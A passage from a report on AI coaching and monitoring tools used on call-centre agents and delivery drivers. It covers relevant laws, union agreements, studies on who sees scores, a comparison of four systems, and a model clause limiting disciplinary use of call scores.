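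The court later paused the case to wait for a Supreme Court decision. Law360's *Cross et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reports that on 12 June 2026 both sides asked to resume the case and begin exchanging evidence. Nobody has yet ruled on whether Amazon was the drivers' employer or whether their account is true.

To avoid this dispute, California's new laws define an employer as anyone who directly or indirectly controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions. A pizza chain that set the pass mark for its franchisees' drivers might fit that definition. The emotion law also names companies that hire through a labour contractor. Both laws protect only employees, so they don't cover gig couriers who count as independent contractors.

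### What a worker can ask for

| Tool feature | Rule | Where | What the worker can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording calls | Wiretap Act; all-party consent laws | Federal; about a dozen states | Damages for secret recording |
| Measuring a voice or face | Biometric Information Privacy Act | Illinois | Written notice and a release before collection |
| Picking up talk about pay or a union | National Labor Relations Act | Federal | A labour board investigation; bargaining, if there is a union |
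| Marking down an accent or impairment | Title VII; Americans with Disabilities Act | Federal | An investigation; an accommodation for a disability |
| Using AI for promotion, training or discipline | Human Rights Act | Illinois | Notice that the employer uses AI |
| Setting a warehouse speed quota | Assembly Bill 701 and similar laws | California and several other states | In California, the written quota and 90 days of their own data |
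| Inferring emotions | Assembly Bill 1883 | California, from January 2027 | An end to it, through the Labor Commissioner |
| Scoring that leads to a warning or dismissal | Senate Bill 947 | California, from July 2027 | A human check, a written notice and a description of their data |

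## Writing rules that separate coaching from surveillance

Few laws stop an employer from basing a disciplinary warning on a coaching score. A German works council can withhold its agreement, and from July 2027 California will require managers to corroborate some scores, but most workers are protected only by what their employer puts in writing. The written rules need to state that the tool is for coaching only, what it records, who can see the results and when the data is deleted.

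### Six questions to ask about any tool

1. How much does the tool record? It might analyse a few calls a month, every call or the whole shift.
2. Can anyone tell which worker a result is about? Removing the name doesn't help if the rota shows who was working.
3. Who sees the result first? It could go to the worker, a coach, a line manager or a screen that the whole crew can read.
4. Can the result affect pay, shifts, discipline or dismissal? It can if a manager reads it before an appraisal, even if no rule mentions it.
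5. Can the worker see the result and get it changed? This takes access to the recording and a reviewer with the authority to correct the mark.
6. How long do the employer and the vendor keep it?

Whether scores can affect pay or discipline comes closest to deciding whether a tool is used for coaching or surveillance, because that separates developmental from evaluative use. But an employer who says they can't is making a promise about the future. The answers to the other questions determine how easily a manager could break that promise and whether anyone would notice. If managers can open two years of scores for any named agent, the promise depends on every manager resisting the temptation to use them in a difficult dismissal.

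The other answers can mislead when taken alone. A supervisor who listens to only three calls, looking for grounds to dismiss someone, is not coaching. Practice software can record every word and do no harm if only the worker sees the results. Coaches also have to identify workers to know whom to help. Deleting scores after 30 days does nothing for a driver who was written up on the second day.

### When a coaching tool reveals serious misconduct

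A coach who opens a call to discuss the agent's tone might hear the agent copying down a customer's card number to use later. Employers reasonably object that they can't promise to ignore this, because the customer is at risk and the company could be liable if it knew and did nothing. Workers also gain little from a promise that their employer will break the first time it matters.

Exceptions tend to grow. The American phone company AT&T Mobility agreed with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) that managers could pick extra calls for coaching. Under CWA's *2024 Labor Agreement* (2024), those calls can't count toward discipline "except in the event of misconduct". The letter setting this rule doesn't define misconduct, so a manager could apply the word to theft or to a rude remark.

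The agreement covering drivers at the parcel company UPS bars discipline based solely on GPS or telematics unless the driver has been dishonest, which it defines as intending to defraud the company. Teamsters for Democratic Union, a reform group within the drivers' union, says in *Technology & Discipline* that UPS has used this exception to fire drivers for recording an attempted delivery on a package they had missed, and for other shortcuts that managers sometimes encourage. It says drivers have repeatedly lost their challenges. This is one side's account, but an exception aimed at theft could plausibly be applied to everyday shortcuts in this way.

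A closed list works better than a general term. The City of New York's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (2026) lists the only alerts from city vehicles that can lead to discipline, including driving at least 20 miles per hour over the limit, using a vehicle for an unauthorised trip, and tampering with the device. The city doesn't claim that this is coaching, and the penalties are open-ended, but drivers can find out in advance which alerts count against them. A coaching agreement could use a much shorter list as its only exception.

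The rules should also distinguish between coming across misconduct and searching for it. Suppose 100 agents handle 20,000 calls a month, and two of those calls involve serious misconduct. Software that catches both and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag about 102 calls, roughly 98% of them wrongly. An employer that searches its coaching records this way will accuse many honest workers. A coach who comes across something on the list should pass the recording, without the score, to someone who will listen to it and hear the worker's side.

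Worker representatives should hear about every use of the exception. Two cases a year in a workforce of 100 would be unremarkable, but thirty would suggest that the employer was using the coaching tool to discipline people.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the six questions to Patty, Co-op Legal Services' call scoring, the trainer dashboard in the study by Fouarge and colleagues, and Drivosity as Corrin Kearney described it at one Texas store. "Unclear" means that the answer isn't in press reports or published studies, though it may be in the company's staff policy.

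| Question | Patty | European trainer dashboard | Co-op call scoring | Drivosity, Texas store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much does it record? | Speech during each drive-through order | Every call | Every call, on more than 50 points | Every delivery trip |
| Can anyone tell which worker it is about? | Disputed: Burger King says managers see team figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who sees the result first? | Managers can see summaries; unclear whether workers can | The trainer | Managers use the results; unclear whether agents see them first | Unclear, but a leaderboard shows the whole crew |
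| Can it affect pay or discipline? | Unclear; Burger King says it isn't for scoring individuals | Unclear | Unclear; Co-op says the tool makes no decisions | Yes, a score below 85 leads to a write-up |
| Can the worker see and contest it? | Unclear | Agents saw some charts; unclear whether they could contest them | Unclear | They can see it, but a driver captain had to write people up even for justified braking |
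| How long does the company keep it? | Unclear; Burger King says the tool is not meant to record conversations | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the Texas store has a clear answer on discipline. By Kearney's account, it was judging drivers, whatever the vendor calls the product. Wilkins adds that employees say nobody explains the scores clearly. A store that used the same software without the write-ups and the leaderboard would do much better on the test.

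The European dashboard looks most like coaching, because a trainer read the results and turned them into advice. But if a team manager or the personnel department could also open it, only custom limited it to coaching, and agents would need to know that before trusting it.

Co-op is the hardest to classify. Checking legal advice for errors is evaluation, even if the agent also gets helpful feedback. It might be more honest to run two processes, one for compliance and one for coaching, with separate rules and access.

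Whether Patty counts as coaching or surveillance under these rules depends on whether Burger King's or Entrepreneur's description of it is right. A worker representative could settle much of that question by asking to see a manager's screen.

It is unclear how long the data is kept for all four, although any of these companies could answer in a sentence. When a buyer or a worker representative can't get an answer, it makes sense to assume the worst until the company gives a better answer in writing, because the company, unlike the workers, can find out.

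### Who should see the results

The best evidence on managers' access to monitoring data comes from an experiment by Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 886 people read descriptions of monitoring systems and said how they would react. When managers could see the data, participants thought the system invaded their privacy more, felt more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept it, according to the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's summary, *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring*.

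This is direct evidence that workers care who sees the data. However, people imagining a system may react differently from people who have worked under one for a year, and the summary gives no effect sizes. The experiment also did not test whether anyone works better when managers can't see the data.

The simplest way to act on this finding is to show results to the worker first. Some vendors don't do this. In a statement published by US Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Ameenah Salaam of the CWA described call software such as Cogito and CallMiner that coaches agents automatically and also flags them to managers on live dashboards. An agent prompted by such a system has to worry about who else knows they needed the prompt.

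Worker-first access gives the employer less information about who is struggling. It could also leave the weakest workers alone with advice they can't absorb, which was a problem in the sales-agent study by Luo and colleagues. In the European call centre, the gains came when a trainer saw the data, so an employer that showed it only to workers might lose some of those gains. A reasonable compromise is to give the worker a few days to read the result and report errors before a coach sees it, provided the coach has no say in pay or discipline. Urgent safety warnings should go straight to the worker, because only the worker can act on them in time.

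#### Team figures and small groups

Managers who plan training may need only team figures. The University of Hohenheim in Germany studied AI quality checks in call centres through workplace observations and interviews. Its guide for employers recommends using AI to find patterns across topics and teams, without rating individual performance. The advice is well informed, but the project did not compare centres that followed it with centres that didn't.

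A minimum group size stops a manager from working out one person's score from the average of a team of two, but the manager can still do it by comparing two larger groups. Suppose ten agents average 84, and a manager runs the report again without one of them and gets 85. The missing agent's score must be 10 × 84 − 9 × 85 = 75. The software therefore has to use fixed groups that managers can't change.

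The drawback mainly affects small sites. A restaurant with four people on a shift would get no shift figures, only a monthly figure for the store. A coach also can't tell from a team average whom to help, so team reporting works best alongside results that go to the worker.

Some employers reveal individual data only when it is unusual. Germany's Federal Labour Court considered such rules in a 2017 case, reproduced by Omnilex (2017). A clerk's figures appeared in the system's reports when they crossed a threshold above or below the norm, and only the clerk and the clerk's direct superior could open the underlying data. The court still held the rules invalid, because recording clerks' individual work steps throughout the day intruded too seriously on their personal rights. Even careful limits on access may not make up for recording nearly everything.

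### How to word a ban on disciplinary use

Calling monitoring developmental is unlikely to reassure anyone unless a rule backs up the claim. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) surveyed 223 employees of Chinese online finance companies twice in 2024. It first asked whether their employer monitored people to help them work better (developmental) or to prevent misconduct (preventive), and later asked them to rate their own performance.

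They expected developmental monitoring to be associated with better performance and preventive monitoring with worse. Both were associated with better performance, and the link was slightly stronger for preventive monitoring (0.193 against 0.158 for assigned tasks, and 0.287 against 0.240 for helpful behaviour beyond assigned tasks). A manager could take this to mean that the purpose of monitoring makes no difference.

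A more likely explanation is that employees did not tell the two purposes apart. Their answers on developmental and preventive monitoring had a correlation of 0.848, about as high as two questionnaires with this much random error could reach if they measured the same thing. The performance figures are also self-ratings, and confident people may rate both themselves and their employer generously. So the study provides little evidence about whether a real difference in how employers use monitoring would matter, but it suggests that workers can't see a difference that exists only in the employer's intentions.

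The word "solely" can limit how much a written ban protects workers. Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), which covers UPS until 2028, bars discipline based solely on telematics, so a manager can still use a poor reading together with a customer complaint. Solomon's *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies* quotes the union's president, Sean O'Brien, describing the ban more broadly, as "UPS cannot use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers". The Teamsters' (2023) summary for members keeps the word "solely". Workers should check the clause itself rather than rely on how it was announced.

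The same agreement is much stricter about sensors that face the driver. UPS may not use them "during any phase of a disciplinary process", which rules out combining them with other evidence.

A total ban on monitoring is stricter still. The data-centre company Evoque agreed with its technicians' union that it "will not use electronic monitoring as a basis for discipline" and will not electronically monitor employees at all (CWA (2022)). The one-sentence promise doesn't define monitoring or list any exceptions, so it is unclear whether it covers the door badges and security cameras that a data centre presumably has.

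The main drawback of a ban is that the employer loses evidence of persistently poor work. It can get that evidence from a separate assessment that workers know about, in which a person listens to a few calls. Assuming the same spread of call scores as earlier, the average score from eight calls a month has a standard error of about 5.3 points, which falls to about 3.1 after three months. This is less precise than scoring every call, but good enough to spot an agent who is far below the rest.

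### Deletion, appeals and audits

Deleting scores protects workers even from managers who ignore the policy, because nobody can misuse a deleted score. The French court that reduced Amazon's fine still faulted the company for keeping every indicator on every worker for 31 days without showing why. Employers can often keep scores for less time if they give feedback quickly. AT&T Mobility's managers generally have to discuss a call with the agent within the agent's next two working days, and the score is much less useful for coaching after that.

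But deletion destroys evidence that workers may need. An agent who suspects that the software penalises an accent needs months of scores to show it. The worker should be able to keep a copy or pause deletion, and the employer should keep audit results with names removed. The deletion rule also has to cover the vendor's copies and any summaries that still identify someone.

Appeals help only if the reviewer can change the mark, and the British call-centre interviews tentatively suggest that workers are less resentful of scoring when the reviewer can. If 100 agents each contest three marks a month and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the reviews take 75 hours a month, or about half of a full-time job. An employer that finds this too expensive can drop the criteria that cause most of the disputes.

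#### Audits and updates

Joint audits let worker representatives check accuracy for themselves, but the audits need records, which can become another form of monitoring. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about the records organisations keep to make algorithms accountable. It found tensions between internal and external demands, and employees who resisted the record-keeping. In a call centre, for example, a log of who opened which score protects agents but also tracks their coaches. Auditors can limit the problem by working from a small sample with the names removed.

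An audit also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model works agreement on AI from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, requires a new agreement only if an update fundamentally changes something over which the works council has a say. The existing agreement covers other updates. The employer tells the council about them and may pass on the vendor's description, but doesn't have to report pure security and stability fixes.

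Consulting the works council only when an update adds a feature is sensible for routine fixes, since councils don't want to meet about every patch. It works less well for call scoring, because a new language model can change everyone's scores without adding a feature. A better trigger is the size of the change in scores. The employer can run the old and new versions on the same calls and count how many scores differ. Running the old version twice first gives a baseline, since its scores may vary between runs.

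#### A trial that ends by itself

Rules are easiest to negotiate before the employer depends on the tool. The main version of the vbw template instead lets the employer introduce a system provisionally while talks continue, though the template also lists alternatives such as deadlines and referral to a conciliation body. Provisional use gives the employer experience with the tool but removes most of the pressure to finish the talks.

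A trial should stop on a fixed date unless both sides renew it in writing. Both sides then have to decide whether to continue, which gives workers some influence over problems nobody predicted. The employer will probably pay a higher rate for a six-month contract than for a three-year one, and may lose some of the time it spent on training. Those drawbacks are small compared with being locked into a tool that staff distrust or that scores calls badly.

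### What unions have won and how it held up

Limits on listening to calls predate AI. Under a letter in the AT&T Mobility contract, managers may observe at most eight calls per agent a month. The manager chooses the first call, and then the two sides take turns, so agents can pick calls that went well. The calls an agent picks must last at least three minutes. The letter bars managers from using extra coaching calls or calibration calls in discipline, but it doesn't bar them from using these eight. Calibration normally means checking that managers score calls the same way.

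CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28*, which covers another AT&T unit, explains why members care about monitoring limits. Negotiators recalled that before the union won those limits, members feared secret listening, and managers could keep monitoring one person until they found an excuse to fire them. The company was proposing to monitor some calls secretly again and discipline people based on the results. The report gives only the union's side.

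The Mobility contract limits how many calls a manager may observe, which may not work well for AI scoring. If software scores all 200 of an agent's calls and the manager opens eight, the company could argue that it has observed only eight. A union that wants the limit to remain effective should define observing to include transcription and scoring by software.

The UPS agreement provides that "Vehicles may not be equipped with inward-facing cameras" and bans audio and video recording in the cab. Sensors that face the driver may sound an alert about distracted driving, but UPS may use them to identify coaching needs only while a driver is at its training school or in the 30-day qualifying period.

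Enforcing this has been harder. Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors* reports that managers in some areas have called experienced drivers into the office over sensor alerts. The group calls this a clear violation and advises drivers to file a grievance. It also says Lytx, the manufacturer, has confirmed that the devices inside the vans don't record audio or video.

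WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, argues that a device can detect distraction only by using AI to analyse what an inward-facing sensor picks up, and that this breaks the ban on cameras. It also quotes a statement that the alert data is disabled and doesn't appear in Lytx's portal. If so, it is unclear how managers learned of the alerts, although the reports may describe different periods.

The agreement gives the union a right to evidence that any driver-facing camera is disabled, but no right to check who receives the sensor data, which is now in dispute. The union can ask for a meeting about misuse and pursue grievances, but neither critic reports how a grievance over the sensors ended.

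Deutsche Telekom and its group works council agreed in 2022 on limits for AI generally. The text published by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour agreements, bars AI from analysing or influencing employees' emotions or mental state. Regulators read the European ban as limited to biometric data, but this rule has no such limit, so it could reach software that infers an agent's mood from a transcript. Employees affected by a system's conclusions can also ask for a review.

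In the clearest reported win for a union, an arbitrator ruled for journalists at the news outlet Politico after management introduced AI tools without the safeguards they had negotiated, according to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*. The case involved journalism rather than coaching tools, but it shows that an arbitrator can hold an employer to terms on AI.

Disputes also need to be settled quickly, because a dismissed worker may not be able to wait a year. AT&T Mobility and the CWA have a fast process for discipline cases, in which each side gets three hours and the arbitrator can rule after a 30-minute recess. Both sides must agree to use it, and the rulings set no precedent, so the next worker must argue the same point again. Workers without a union usually have no arbitrator at all, and their employer can often rewrite its policy when it likes. These workers would gain most from a rule that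 names an outside person to settle disputes.

### A model clause for call scoring

This sample clause is for a unionised call centre with about 100 agents, where software transcribes calls and scores them against a list of criteria. The numbers are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would need to fit them to local law. If there is no union, elected staff representatives could take its place. An employer that needs to check calls for compliance should write separate rules for those checks.

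1. Purpose. The Company will use the software only to help agents improve. In this agreement, "results" means transcripts, marks, scores, prompts and anything else the software produces about an agent.
2. Recording. The software will analyse customer calls only. It will not analyse breaks or conversations between colleagues, and it will not infer an agent's emotions from voice or words.
3. Access. The agent sees each result first. After five working days, the agent's coach may see it. The coach takes no part in decisions about the agent's pay, discipline, promotion or dismissal. Managers receive only monthly averages for fixed groups of at least ten agents.
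4. No use in decisions. The Company will not use results in any decision about an agent's pay, shifts, ranking, promotion, discipline or dismissal, whether alone or with other evidence.
5. Serious misconduct. If a coach comes across a call that appears to show theft, fraud, a threat of violence or discriminatory abuse, the coach may send the recording, without any score, to the Company's investigator. The Company will not search results for misconduct. The investigator will listen to the whole call, give the agent a copy and hear the agent's account. The Company will tell the Union within ten working days each time it uses this exception.
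6. Challenges. An agent may challenge a mark within 15 working days of seeing it. A reviewer who did not coach the agent will listen to the call and may change the mark. If the reviewer does not reply within ten working days, the Company will delete the mark. The Company will carry every correction through to the averages.
7. Deletion. The Company and the vendor will delete results after 30 days, unless a challenge or a misconduct investigation is open or the agent asks to keep them for longer. If the law requires the Company to keep recordings or technical logs, it will store them where coaches and managers cannot open them.
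8. Audits. Twice a year, the Company and the Union will have two people mark 200 randomly chosen calls without seeing the software's marks. If the auditors uphold fewer than 80% of the software's fails on a criterion, the Company will stop using that criterion until both sides agree on a replacement.
9. Changes. Before changing the model, the criteria or the weights, the Company will mark the same 200 calls with the old and new versions. If the share of marks that differ exceeds the old version's own variation by more than two percentage points, the change needs the Union's agreement.
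10. Trial and exit. This agreement lasts six months. If the two sides do not renew it in writing, the Company will switch the software off and delete all results within 30 days. The Company will not sign a vendor contract that prevents this.
11. Enforcement. If the Company breaks this agreement, it will withdraw any decision that relied on the results and remove it from the agent's file. Either side may take a dispute to an arbitrator, who will rule within 20 working days and may order the Company to switch the software off.
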